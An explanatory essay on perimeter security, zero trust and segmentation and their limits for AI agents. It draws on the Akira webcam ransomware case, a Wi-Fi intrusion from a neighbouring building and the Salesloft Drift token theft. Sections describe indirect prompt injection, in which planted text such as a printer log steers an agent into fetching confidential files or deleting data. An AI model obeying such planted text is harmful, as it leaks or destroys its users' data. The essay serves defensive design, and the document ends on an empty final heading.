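# AI agents in compromised environments and the limits of perimeter security

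## Perimeters, zero trust and what AI agents change

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or a ticketing system. Companies now use agents for office work and for running their own computers. For example, an agent might read a server's logs, work out why a program keeps crashing and restart it. To do this, it has to read material from other machines, some of which an intruder may control. Network engineers have worked for more than thirty years on a closely related problem, how to run a network safely when something on it is hostile. Their two main answers are segmentation (dividing a network so that machines in one part can reach only named services in another) and zero trust (checking each request for identity, device state and permission, wherever it comes from). Both help with agents, but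 they govern who may connect to what, and an agent can still go wrong because of what it reads.

### The perimeter, and what happens behind it

Perimeter security guards the edge of a network and largely trusts what is inside. It usually relies on a firewall, a device between an organisation's own network and the internet that lets only certain kinds of traffic across. *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023) places the firewall's rise in the late 1980s and the 1990s, when companies with large collections of networked machines began connecting them to the internet. Firewalls appealed partly because most administrators could not manage to configure every machine well, so they concentrated on the gateway. Doubts about this approach are about as old as the firewall itself. Bill Cheswick, who set up such a gateway at AT&T, called it "a sort of crunchy shell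 around a soft, chewy centre" in 1990. In 1994, a workshop of the Internet Architecture Board recorded the worry that firewalls encourage lax security behind them.

A small office might have four devices on one network: an employee's laptop, a file server, a printer and a security camera. A firewall blocks uninvited connections from the internet, but inside the network every device can reach every other because that is convenient. The laptop sends jobs to the printer, the printer saves scans on the file server, and the camera stores recordings there too.

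Now the employee opens a malicious attachment, and an intruder gains control of the laptop. Traffic between the laptop and the file server never crosses the firewall, so the firewall cannot block it. The intruder can explore the network from the laptop, find the file server and open the shared folders with the employee's saved login. If someone cleans the laptop a week later, the intruder may already have a foothold on the camera, which runs old software and is easy to overlook. Security engineers use the term "lateral movement" for an intruder's spread from the first compromised machine or account to others.

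The central failure of perimeter security, according to *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), is that once attackers are through the perimeter, "further lateral movement is unhindered". The document, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-207, counts such movement among the biggest challenges for US federal agencies. It also says that a strong gateway blocks attackers on the internet, but does much less against an attack that starts inside and nothing for an employee working from home or for data on a cloud provider's machines.

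### From the Jericho Forum to zero trust

The first organised campaign against perimeter security came from companies that used it. In 2003 a group of corporate security chiefs, mostly based in the UK and from companies such as Royal Mail, BP and Standard Chartered Bank, founded the Jericho Forum, named after the biblical city whose walls fell. They argued that the perimeter had already gone. Partners and contractors needed access from outside, staff needed systems that other companies ran, and each exception made another hole. Paul Simmonds, one of the founders, told Spencer and Pizio that in the 1990s the drug company AstraZeneca had 137,000 active network addresses inside its perimeter and about 2,500 undocumented firewall rules.

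The Forum proposed protecting the assets themselves instead. One of its favourite examples was a cash box that stains its banknotes with ink when a thief forces it open. The notes lose their value to the thief, so the van needs less armour. The group published eleven "commandments" in 2007, pressed suppliers to build products that followed them, and wound up in 2013. John Kindervag named the broader idea "zero trust" while an analyst at the research firm Forrester.

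The best-known working example comes from Google. On 12 January 2010 the company disclosed an attack originating in China that had stolen intellectual property. The campaign became known as Operation Aurora, and Ellis (2019) recounts in *9 Years After* that it targeted at least 20 organisations. According to *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, a website about the resulting design, Google began rethinking its internal security after that attack. Google staff give a different account. In *How Google adopted BeyondCorp*, Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams (2019) date the rethink to 2011 and do not mention Aurora. They point to staff working from cafés and buses, contractors who sat in the office but needed only a few systems, services moving to the cloud, and compromised laptops that people regularly carried inside the perimeter. The attack may well have made the change more urgent, but the perimeter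 was also failing in everyday use.

In *BeyondCorp*, Ward and Beyer (2014) announced that Google would stop relying on a privileged internal network and move its corporate applications to the internet. Under the new design, being on a particular network does not give a user access to anything. Access depends on what Google knows about the user and the device, and Google checks every request, not only the first.

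NIST turned this line of work into general guidance in 2020. Rose and colleagues defined zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege access decisions for each request "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". Least privilege means giving a person, program or agent only the permissions its task needs. Practitioners call the quoted part of the definition "assume breach", which means designing as though an intruder were already inside and trusting the office network no more than hotel Wi-Fi.

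### How zero trust decides a request

Suppose the employee, on the laptop, asks for the payroll folder on the file server. In the NIST design a policy enforcement point stands in front of the folder and blocks the connection until there is a decision. A separate component, the policy engine, makes that decision. A third, the policy administrator, carries it out by issuing a credential for the session and configuring the enforcement point to open the path, or to close it. The engine works from several kinds of information:

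- Who is asking: the account, the permissions attached to it, and how strongly the person or program has proved its identity.
- From what device: the operating system version, missing security updates, installed software and known weaknesses.
- For which resource: the minimum conditions that the owners of the data have set for it.
- In what circumstances: the time, the location, the account's past behaviour and current reports of attacks elsewhere.

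Approval covers one resource for one session. Permission to open the payroll folder doesn't give access to the camera recordings, and the engine can revoke that permission during the session if the laptop starts behaving oddly.

Google's version shows how much record-keeping this takes. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes an inventory of company devices that drew on more than 15 sources and took in about three million changes a day. A program used those records to assign each device a trust tier, and each resource required a minimum tier. A central service decided whether to allow access, and gateways enforced its decisions. A laptop without some minor updates dropped to a middle tier and lost access to a few applications. A laptop that lacked a critical update, or whose antivirus software reported an infection, might reach only the services that could repair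 it. A change in a device's status usually reached the gateways in under a second.

If the intruder steals the employee's password and tries it from a machine abroad, the request fails because the device is unknown. An intruder working on the employee's own laptop is harder to stop, because both the account and the device are genuine. Unless the inventory registers the infection, the engine will approve access to anything the employee could have opened. The intruder gets the employee's folders but not the whole server, which reduces the harm without detecting the intruder.

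The inputs to access decisions are another weakness. Tishbi and colleagues warn that unreliable data about staff and devices leads to wrong decisions, and some of the data about a device comes from programs running on that device. Google's engineers compared sources and looked for conflicts so that no decision depended on a single report. In attestation, a more formal approach to the same problem, a machine supplies signed evidence about its hardware and software for another party to check.

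### Dividing the office

Segmentation restricts the connections between machines. An administrator could put the camera in a part of the network where it can reach only the recording service on the file server. The printer could accept jobs only from the laptop and send scans only to one folder. The laptop could reach the file-sharing service but not the server's administration page. An intruder who takes over the camera could then attack one service instead of three machines.

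But ordinary segments are often large, and the machines in one can usually connect to each other. If the office grows to thirty laptops in a single staff segment, one infected laptop can still attack the other twenty-nine. Microsegmentation makes segments smaller by giving each machine or small group of related machines its own gateway, or by running a firewall on each machine. Rose and colleagues explain the aim by comparing the network to an airport, where everyone in the departure area is trusted because they passed the same checkpoint. NIST calls such an area an implicit trust zone, and zero trust tries to make it as small as possible by moving the checkpoint up to each resource.

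Printers and cameras fit poorly into zero trust because they often can't run the software needed to prove their identity or report their condition. Osborn and colleagues had staff enter assignments for printers by hand, and suggested that internet-connected gadgets might need a separate trust tier because keeping certificates on them could be infeasible. Devices like these tend to depend most on segmentation, since the policy engine has the poorest information about them.

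Another limit of segmentation is that it controls which connections exist, but not whether the content sent over them is true or what the recipient does after reading it. This matters little for people and a great deal for agents. The camera is supposed to write to the file server, so an intruder on the camera can write there too.

### Agents act on what they read

An agent works in a loop. A person or another program gives it an instruction, and the model generates a tool call, such as a request to read a log file. The surrounding software runs the call and adds the result, called the tool output, to the model's input. The model then generates its next action from that whole input, which includes the original instruction, its earlier steps and the tool output. The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or the software stops it.

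Tool output is therefore part of the input that determines an agent's next action. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described how an attacker could exploit this by placing text in material that a model will read, so that the model treats it as an instruction. They named the technique indirect prompt injection. The attacker needs no access to the model or to the user's account. The team demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat (then running on GPT-4), code-completion tools and test applications of their own. Text on a web page, invisible to the user, could steer Bing Chat when the user had the page open beside it. They compared letting a model process untrusted text to letting a computer run untrusted code.

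Models have changed a great deal since 2023, but they remain vulnerable to prompt injection because of how they work. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs and an applicant who hides text in a CV that the model treats as an instruction to approve it. SQL injection, an older attack, looks similar because someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent it by passing the user's text to the database through a channel that the database never interprets as a command. A language model has no such channel, since it receives everything as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark some of the text as data or train the model to give its instructions priority, and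 both lower the odds of a successful attack. David C expects that nothing will remove the risk in the way that the database fix did.

Security engineers have long called a program in this position a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler, a program that translates source code, at the computing company Tymshare. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the administrators gave it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When one user named the billing file as the destination, the operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

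No single check failed. The user had no permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used that permission on the user's behalf. A program is a confused deputy when someone gets it to use its legitimate authority to do something they have no authority to do themselves. The engineers first added a way for the compiler to declare which of its two authorities it was using, but soon found other programs that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that each identify a particular file and carry permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a token for the debugging file, but would have no token for the billing file to give it.

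David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. The comparison is apt, but the agent's case is worse because whoever writes a line in a printer's log has no standing to ask the agent for anything. Hardy's user was at least a customer whose requests the compiler was meant to serve, and supplied a file name where the program expected one.

### A valid identity and an intruder's words

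Suppose the office has an AI agent that has its own account and runs on a fully updated machine. It can read device logs, open files on the server and send email to the firm that repairs the equipment. The employee asks it to find out why scans keep failing, so it fetches the printer's log. But an intruder controls the printer and has put text in the log that the agent treats as part of its task, so the agent then requests the contracts folder.

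When an agent asks to read a folder, the policy engine checks that the account belongs to the agent, that the agent has proved its identity, that the machine is in good order, and that the agent has permission to read the folder. If all of this is true, the engine approves the request. The central difficulty in applying zero trust to agents is that none of these checks covers what prompted the request, so an agent with a verified identity and valid permissions can still be acting on text written by an intruder.

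Segmentation has the same problem. The administrator has blocked the printer from connecting to the contracts folder, and the rule works. But the agent reads from both the printer and the server. Each connection would look harmless on a diagram of permitted connections, yet together they let the intruder's text cross between the two segments through the agent.

The older rules are still very useful here. David C suggests judging an agent by the worst that could happen if the attacker had its tools directly. By that test, an agent that can only read device logs could at worst produce a wrong diagnosis. If it can also access the file server and send outgoing email, it could leak the contracts. The same article cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes. An agent that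 has just read the printer's log would then have only the printer's access until someone clears it. The rule is simple, but following it strictly would make agents much less useful, because they often need to read in one place and act in another.

The policy engine in NIST's design can look for odd requests by weighing departures from an account's usual behaviour. This works best for accounts with steady habits, and a general-purpose agent may have a different job every hour. Google likewise wrote in *Beyond Zero* (2026) that its own system, BeyondCorp, had assumed human users, actions at human speed and the application as the right boundary for trust, and that these assumptions were "no longer sufficient". The replacement, which Adkins and Ramamoorthy outline in *Going Beyond Zero* (2026), covers both people and agents. It authorises each action on each resource and takes into account what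 the user is supposed to be working on, which at least adds the missing check. Google reports better detection of access abuse in early internal use but gives no figures.

### Where the intruder sits

The right defence depends on what the intruder controls, and three situations need separate treatment.

If an intruder compromises the machine an agent runs on, they can read the agent's credentials, alter its instructions or use its tools without involving the model, so the model's resistance to manipulation hardly matters. Zero trust's checks on device state are useful here because the policy engine can cut the machine off if they reveal the infection, but the intruder has a strong incentive to keep the machine's reports looking healthy.

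An intruder may compromise a source that the agent reads, such as an office printer, while the agent's own machine and account remain sound. The intruder can then influence the agent only through content. That content may include indirect prompt injection, but it may also contain no instructions at all. If a log falsely shows that a server's disk is full, an agent that obeys only its user may still delete files to make room, and a filter for hidden instructions would not flag the log. It is more useful to ask whether the agent can confirm the log's contents from a source the intruder does not control, and how much the agent is allowed to do before it has confirmed them.

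An intruder may also break into a service connected to the agent, such as an outside supplier's chat or ticketing system. Such services often hold delegated tokens, which are credentials that let one service act on another for a user without the user's password. An intruder who steals these tokens can use them directly, even when the agent is not running. The intruder does not need to deceive the model and may leave no suspicious text to find afterwards. The harm depends on how much each token permits, how long it stays valid and whether anyone checks where it is used from.

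One machine can belong under more than one of these headings. A ticketing system is a source when the agent reads a ticket, and a connected service when the system holds a token for the company's files. An intruder in the system could plant a misleading ticket or steal the token, and a defence against misleading tickets would not protect the token.

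## A webcam used to spread ransomware past security software

*Camera off* (2025), an incident report by the security consultancy S-RM, describes how a criminal group called Akira encrypted a company's files from a webcam after security software had stopped it from doing so on a server. Akira uses ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the group can demand money to restore them. According to IT Brew, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said in January 2024 that Akira had hit more than 250 organisations and claimed about $42 million in ransoms.

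### From the server to the webcam

The intruders entered through a remote access service, which lets staff connect from outside the office. To be able to return, they installed AnyDesk, a legitimate program for controlling a computer remotely. They then copied data out of the network. Later they used Microsoft's remote desktop feature to move to a Windows server. Administrators use this feature every day, so an intruder using it is hard to spot.

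The company had endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which runs on individual computers and monitors their programs and files, blocking any that look malicious. The intruders put their ransomware on the server in a compressed file, but the EDR software quarantined the file before they could unpack it.

The intruders then took control of a webcam and ran a Linux version of their ransomware on it, encrypting files across the network from there. They had scanned the internal network and found several small connected devices, including webcams and a fingerprint scanner. S-RM's summary puts this scan after the failed attempt on the server, but its detailed account puts it before.

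A webcam can do this through file sharing, which lets one machine open and change files stored on another. According to SC Media, the intruders connected the company's shared folders to the webcam. The ransomware could then read files over the network, encrypt them and write them back. Because it ran on the webcam, the EDR software on the server had no malicious program to find there. The server only received requests from a device on the internal network to read and change files. S-RM notes that this method, though good enough here, is much less efficient than other ways of deploying ransomware.

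The Akira case was unusual in its use of a camera, but encrypting files from another machine was already common. Microsoft reported in 2023 that about 60% of human-operated ransomware attacks used remote encryption, and that unmanaged devices, which a company's security staff do not administer, were a major target.

### Why the camera was useful

S-RM gives three likely reasons why Akira chose the webcam. The webcam had critical vulnerabilities, which allowed outsiders to view its picture and run commands on it. It ran a small version of Linux that accepted the same commands as an ordinary Linux computer, so Akira could use ransomware it already had. It also had no EDR software, and S-RM doubts any would have fitted in its limited storage.

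Nobody was monitoring the webcam's traffic either. S-RM thinks the attack's increase in file-sharing traffic between the webcam and the server might have alerted the security team if they had been. The company may have had no way to protect the webcam itself, but it could have monitored the network around it. Cameras usually have predictable traffic, such as video sent to one recorder, so a sudden exchange of thousands of files with a server should be easier to spot on a camera than on an employee's laptop.

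The server's trust in the account was probably another weakness. S-RM does not identify the account the intruders used to open the shared folders from the webcam, but file sharing normally requires one, and they had already logged in to a server. If they reused a stolen account, the server checked the account but not whether a webcam should be using it. A system like Google's BeyondCorp, which also checks the device, would probably have denied the webcam access.

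### How common the gap is

Akira accounted for 15% of the incidents S-RM handled in 2024, more than any other group. In 40% of that year's incidents, the victim had EDR software on at least some machines, and attackers got past it because it was missing from some machines, poorly monitored or badly configured. S-RM's *Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026*, which draws on more than 800 incidents from 2025, attributes to Akira 33% of those in which investigators identified the attacker. The 2024 figure is a share of all incidents, so the two percentages don't show that Akira's share doubled.

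Among the ransomware victims of 2025, 53% had some EDR software, but only 22% had it on all their systems and actively monitored it. Most of the others had a more basic problem than a webcam, having left ordinary computers unprotected or had nobody reading the alerts. But even a company in the 22% may own cameras, printers and door scanners that cannot run the software, and a report of full coverage may exclude them.

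According to Infonaligy's summary of At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026), 60% of Akira's victims had a leading EDR product at the time of the attack. An insurer sees the attacks that succeeded and led to a claim, so the figure can't show how often these products fail, but it does show that many companies bought one and still lost their files.

Akira has remained active, claiming 299 victims on its website in the first half of 2026, according to Cynet's *1H 2026 ECHO Report Insights* (2026). In every Akira break-in that Cynet traced to its origin, the intruders had entered through the same type of remote access gateway. Attackers usually get in by familiar routes like this one, and they rarely use a webcam as the next step.

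### What would have limited the damage

S-RM recommends that companies, at a minimum, monitor the traffic of small connected devices for anomalies. It also recommends regularly checking what is on the internal network, installing updates promptly, replacing factory passwords, and switching devices off when they aren't needed. SC Media reports that fixing the webcam's flaws could have prevented the attack, but this seems too strong, because the intruders had already stolen data before they used the webcam and their scan had found other devices to try.

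S-RM's advice to segment small connected devices is more robust because it doesn't depend on finding every flaw. In this case, the most important rule would have been to block webcams from opening file-sharing connections to servers. Even with full control of the webcam, Akira could not then have used it to encrypt files on the server. Blocking connections to the webcam would also have helped, by making it harder to take over from elsewhere in the network.

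The rule is harder to apply when a camera saves its recordings in a shared folder, as the one in the example office does. The camera then needs some file access, which the administrator has to limit to that folder. An intruder who controlled the camera could still destroy the recordings, but not the payroll files.

### Entry through a neighbour's Wi-Fi

The webcam belonged to the victim, but in a case described by Koessel, Adair and Lancaster (2024) in *The Nearest Neighbor Attack*, intruders reached their target through computers belonging to other organisations nearby. The three researchers work for Volexity, the security firm that investigated the attack.

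In early February 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine, Volexity found an intruder on a server at an unnamed organisation in Washington, D.C., trying to copy out sensitive system data. The attackers wanted information about projects and experts connected with Ukraine. According to TechTarget's *Volexity details Russia's novel 'Nearest Neighbor Attack'* (2024), they had guessed passwords across many accounts on the organisation's public services and found working ones for three employees. Those services also required a second proof of identity, so the passwords were not enough. The office Wi-Fi required only a username and password, but the attackers were thousands of miles out of range.

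The intruders got within range by breaking into an organisation across the street. Help Net Security's *Faraway Russian hackers breached US organization via Wi-Fi* (2024) reports that they used stolen credentials for its virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection for remote staff, which had no second check either. Inside, they looked for a computer with both a wired connection and a Wi-Fi adapter. They controlled it over the wired connection and used the adapter to join the target's Wi-Fi as one of the three employees. SecurityWeek's *Russian Cyberspies Hacked Building Across Street From Target for Wi-Fi Attack* adds that Volexity found the intruders had also connected to both organisations' Wi-Fi from a third organisation nearby.

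The intruders moved from one organisation to the next using valid accounts instead of malware, and once inside they relied heavily on tools that come with Windows. This gave security software little to detect. Volexity traced the connections by comparing network logs from the target and its neighbour. According to heise online's *US company attacked via neighboring third-party WLAN devices*, the intruders always came in through the same three Wi-Fi access points.

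Volexity's investigation lasted a month and a half, but the company could not identify the group until 2024. That April, Microsoft described a tool that it attributed to a single group, and the tool's file names and locations matched those from the Washington intrusion. Volexity then concluded with high confidence that the intruders were Forest Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group linked to Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU.

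After a quiet month, when Volexity believed its clean-up was working, the intruders got back in through the guest Wi-Fi. One computer was reachable from both this network and the wired one that held the organisation's most valuable data, though the organisation thought the two were completely separate. The intruders went through that computer, using an account whose password nobody had reset, and reached the data again.

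More recent attacks have used Wi-Fi to target staff away from the office. Ticong (2026) reports in *Microsoft Warns Russian Hackers Target Hotel Wi-Fi* that Russian hackers have exploited hotel networks to steal corporate travellers' credentials and get into their cloud accounts.

### The missing separation

Both victims had protected the routes where they expected an attack. One had EDR software on its servers, and the other required two-factor authentication on its public services. In each case, the intruders found a less protected system that was connected to what they wanted.

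For the Washington organisation, the useful rule would have been that devices on Wi-Fi could reach the wired servers with sensitive data only through a gateway that required a second proof of identity. Without the gateway, the separation would probably not last long, because employees with laptops need some route to the servers. Volexity recommends separate environments for Wi-Fi and wired networks. MITRE ATT&CK's *Wi-Fi Networks* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, does too, particularly where the wired network gives access to sensitive resources. It also recommends requiring a second proof of identity to join the Wi-Fi. Help Net Security also suggests certificates. If the Wi-Fi had required a certificate that only company devices held, the computer across the street could not have joined with a password alone.

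The return through the guest Wi-Fi was a different failure, because the organisation believed its networks were properly separated, but one computer connected to both was enough to bypass that separation. An administrator who read only the firewall rules could easily have missed this, since traffic could pass through the computer instead of the firewall. Finding it would require checking which machines can reach which networks.

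### What this means for an agent

Neither case involved an AI agent, so the lessons for agents are inferred. If the company with the webcam had used an agent to investigate faults, an employee might have asked it why files on the server would no longer open. The agent might have found the webcam's internal address in the server's records. It could then have learned which device had probably sent the requests, but not who controlled the device, because Akira could take over the webcam without changing its address. In the Washington case, a computer in another building joined the office network under a real employee's name. An agent can therefore treat an internal address as some evidence of where a message came from, but not as evidence that its contents are true.

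People often accept data without much thought from the devices least able to run security software. For example, an agent investigating a suspicious login might check the log of a door's fingerprint scanner to see whether the employee was in the building. An intruder who controls the scanner may be able to add an entry showing that they were, so the log may not be independent confirmation. Steve Ross of S-RM told IT Brew that attackers who can break into a webcam could probably also go after more specialised equipment, such as peripherals on a production line. If they succeeded, an agent that plans maintenance from the equipment's readings would be relying on data the intruder controls.

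An agent could also be misled by a lack of alerts. If it checked the EDR system for alerts about the webcam, it would find none, because the webcam had no EDR software. To interpret a lack of alerts, an agent needs to know whether the device can produce them, so a list of unprotected devices would help.

Better evidence is likely to come from other equipment. The increase in file-sharing traffic would have been visible on the network even if the webcam had reported no problems. Volexity found the neighbour by comparing logs from two organisations, and an agent could compare records in the same way. But network equipment can be compromised too. IT Brew cites figures from the security firm Zscaler in which routers were the most targeted connected devices.

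An agent that reads from cameras and changes files on servers can connect two network segments, much as the computer in Washington did. S-RM's 2026 report recommends treating agents as untrusted identities, with least privilege, continuous monitoring and explicit segmentation from sensitive systems. Under this approach, the agent investigating the damaged files could be allowed to read the device logs and the server's records, while a person makes any repairs.

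## Access tokens stolen from an AI chat supplier: Salesloft Drift

In August 2025, intruders copied business records belonging to companies around the world without having to enter those companies' networks. They used stolen tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat product that businesses put on their websites to talk to visitors. Customers of Drift's owner, the sales software company Salesloft, could connect Drift to Salesforce, an online service where businesses keep records about their own customers. The intruders presented Drift's tokens to Salesforce, which supplied the records. Forest Blizzard had needed a computer within range of the Washington organisation's Wi-Fi, whereas these intruders used a connection that the companies had approved themselves.

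### What Cloudflare approved

One of the victims was Cloudflare, which provides security and other services for websites. As Cloudflare (2025) explained in its account of the theft, it used Salesforce to keep track of customers and handle their support requests, and Drift to let visitors to its website get in touch. Drift therefore needed some access to Cloudflare's Salesforce records. Cloudflare could have given Drift an employee's username and password, but then Drift could have done anything the employee could, and the connection would have broken whenever the employee changed the password. Delegated tokens avoid both problems. Services usually issue them under a standard called OAuth, which works roughly like this:

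1. An administrator at Cloudflare signs in to Salesforce and approves a connection to Drift, with certain permissions, such as reading or creating records.
2. Salesforce issues Drift a token, a long string of characters that stands for this approval.
3. Drift stores the token on its own systems.
4. When Drift needs something from Salesforce, it sends a request with the token attached.
5. Salesforce checks that the token is valid and that its permissions cover the request, then carries out the request.

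The administrator may have to give a second proof of identity in step 1, but nobody gives one in step 4, because the chat has to work at night, when no employee is there to approve it. The second check that kept the Washington intruders from using stolen passwords on public services would therefore not stop someone with a stolen token.

Most of these tokens work for anyone who presents them. The Drift token that the intruders sent to Salesforce was genuine, Cloudflare had approved the application it belonged to, and its permissions covered the request. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), who investigated the campaign for Google, said in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that it did not stem from a vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform. The requests differed from Drift's own mainly in where they came from and how much data the intruders asked for.

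Cloudflare has not said exactly which permissions Drift had, but the intruders' activity shows what those permissions allowed at a minimum. The stolen token let them list every type of record in Cloudflare's Salesforce account, look up customers and users, and export the text of all its support cases. A chat product might need to open a new case or find a visitor's existing one, but it probably would not need to export every case at once.

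### From a code store to customers' tokens

The intrusion began months earlier at Salesloft. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company as saying that an intruder had access to its account on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, from March to June 2025. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows, which are automated jobs that run on GitHub. During the same months, they explored the systems behind Salesloft and Drift.

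The intruder then entered Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud service and took the tokens for its customers' connections, according to a Salesloft statement quoted by CyberScoop. Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account or exactly what they did inside its systems. Programmers often leave credentials in stored code by mistake, which might explain how the intruder moved from GitHub to Amazon's cloud, but this is a guess.

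Drift's systems held working tokens for hundreds of customers, and the intruders could use those tokens from their own rented servers. That was a weakness for the customers even if the chat software had no bug. According to SecurityWeek, Salesloft said the campaign did not result from a weakness in Drift. This may be true of the chat software, since the published accounts describe no flaw in it.

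### Five days in Cloudflare's records

Cloudflare's timeline starts on 9 August, when the intruder tested a customer's Cloudflare access token, which did not work. Cloudflare doesn't know where the token came from, but suggests that the intruder may have found it in data stolen from another Drift customer.

The intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account late on 12 August, using the Salesloft connection's credential. Over the next two days they worked out how Cloudflare organised its records, counted its customers and users, and studied how its staff handled support cases. They also looked up Salesforce's request limits, which Cloudflare thinks helped them avoid detection. After almost 48 hours of inactivity, they came back on 16 August to count the support cases.

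On 17 August the attackers switched to a different server and exported the text of the support cases in just over three minutes. They deleted the record of the export job, but Cloudflare reconstructed what had happened from other logs. The export contained the subject and body of each case along with customers' contact details, but no attachments. Cloudflare found no intrusion into its own services or infrastructure.

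The intruders probably cared most about what customers had pasted into their support requests. Someone asking for help may include a log, a password or an access token without thinking about who else can read it. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own access tokens and replaced them all. It saw no suspicious activity connected with them. Larsen and colleagues judged that the campaign mainly aimed to collect credentials. After exporting the data, the intruders searched it for passwords and keys to other cloud services. A Cloudflare customer that had never used Drift could therefore lose a credential because someone had broken into Salesloft's GitHub account.

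### How many companies, and how access ended

According to Larsen and colleagues, the thefts from Salesforce accounts ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. Google's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By early September, The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 companies that had confirmed that they were affected, several of which sell security products, including Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler. The true number probably lies between the two figures, because the larger may include companies whose tokens the intruders never used and the smaller leaves out any affected companies that kept quiet.

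On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. An access token accompanies each request and normally expires fairly soon. A refresh token lasts longer and lets the application get new access tokens without asking the administrator again. If the companies had cancelled only the access tokens, anyone with a refresh token could have got more.

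Cancelling the tokens closed the route into Salesforce, but the intruders had exported Cloudflare's data three days earlier. Salesloft put a notice on its website the day it cancelled the tokens, but Cloudflare did not connect the notice with its own systems until Salesforce and Salesloft contacted the company on 23 August. Cloudflare then disabled Drift's account, removed all Salesloft software and disconnected every other outside service from Salesforce. It reconnected these services one at a time with new credentials. On 2 September, 16 days after the export, it notified the customers whose data the intruders had taken.

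Salesloft at first wrongly said that only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were exposed, according to a separate CyberScoop report. On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the intruders had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read messages in a few Google Workspace accounts. Google cancelled those tokens, switched off the connection and told Drift customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised. A company that had relied on Salesloft's first statement would have had no reason to cancel its other tokens that week.

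Salesloft took Drift offline in early September. According to The Record, the company said then that there was no evidence of malicious activity on the separate Salesloft platform, whose connection to Salesforce had also been cut as a precaution. A few days later, Salesloft disclosed that the intruder had explored both sets of systems, which The Record says lasted months. The Salesloft platform's connection to Salesforce was restored on 7 September.

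### Nobody had to deceive the chat agent

The intruders wanted the access that Drift's AI chat agent already had, and they used it without involving the agent. The published accounts do not describe anyone manipulating the agent's model. The theft would have worked the same way if Drift had been an ordinary contact form with the same tokens, so training the model to resist indirect prompt injection would have made no difference.

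David C's suggestion to judge an agent by the worst an attacker could do with its tools therefore applies even to an agent that nobody can fool. For Drift, the worst included exporting a customer's entire support history. This test matters more for agents that do more. An agent that manages someone's email, files and calendar needs a token for each, and a company that sells such an agent may hold these tokens for thousands of customers. That makes the company an attractive target even if each customer has given the agent only the access it needs.

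### Why segmentation could not help

The intruders exported Cloudflare's cases by sending requests to Salesforce from a rented server, and Salesforce returned the data. None of this traffic crossed Cloudflare's network, so putting every Cloudflare laptop and server in its own network segment would not have stopped or slowed the export, which took three minutes. The intruders had moved from one organisation to another much as they would move between machines in an office, but they did it through a permission instead of a local network connection.

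Segmentation at the supplier could have protected customers by keeping an intruder in Salesloft's GitHub account from reaching the systems where Drift kept its tokens. ITPro's *Salesloft Drift hackers had access to company GitHub account for months* reports that Salesloft asked Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, to verify the segmentation between Drift and Salesloft. Customers can ask for this separation in a contract, but they can't build it themselves and would find it hard to check.

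Zero trust comes closer, because it checks every request. Salesforce did check that each request carried a valid token, but a policy engine like the one in NIST's design would also consider the device. A company can look up an employee's laptop in its own inventory, but it has no such record of a supplier's servers. The check would also have to happen at Salesforce, where the data was, so Cloudflare could use only the controls that Salesforce offered.

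### Limits that apply to the token

Cloudflare and Google recommended several controls after the theft. Nobody has tested them against this attack, but the published timeline suggests roughly what each would have done.

Narrow permissions would probably have helped most. If Drift's account had only been able to open new cases and read the ones it had opened, the intruders would have got the chat enquiries but not the rest of Cloudflare's support history. Cloudflare advises giving each outside application the least access it needs and never connecting a supplier through an administrator's account. The email thefts offer some evidence that narrow access works. Drift's email tokens covered only the individual accounts set up to work with Drift, so the intruders could not read anyone else's mail at the same company. Google said they entered very few email accounts, though this may be partly because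 they were more interested in Salesforce.

Short credential lifetimes give only limited protection. Google advised customers to set time limits on Salesforce sessions, and Cloudflare began replacing the credentials of its connected services every week. The intruder used Cloudflare's account for about four and a half days, so a weekly replacement might have interrupted them or come too late. Even a one-hour token would have lasted long enough for a three-minute export. Short lifetimes help most when a thief has a copy of an old token and cannot renew it, but they help little when the thief also has the refresh token or is still inside the supplier's systems and can copy each replacement.

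Restricting where a token works would have been a stronger obstacle. Salesforce could have refused any request that used Drift's token but did not come from Drift's servers. The list of permitted addresses would have to be exact. The intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's account from Amazon's cloud service, where Drift's systems also ran, so a rule that accepted any Amazon address would have let them in. Cloudflare also recommends session binding, which ties a session to the program or device that started it, making a copied credential less useful elsewhere. Neither control would stop an intruder who sent requests from inside Drift's systems, but the intruder would have to stay there to do it, which gives the supplier a better chance of noticing.

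Cloudflare's last suggestion is to watch for large exports and for logins from unfamiliar places. An alert about the export would have come too late to stop it, but Cloudflare would have known on 17 August instead of 23 August. An alert about the first login could have come more than four days before the export. Better still, a service could hold any very large export until an employee approved it. These rules should be fairly easy to write for Drift, since a website chat has little reason to download every support case. However, Cloudflare warns that records of traffic between two outside companies can be hard to collect, and without them no alert can be triggered.

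### Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic

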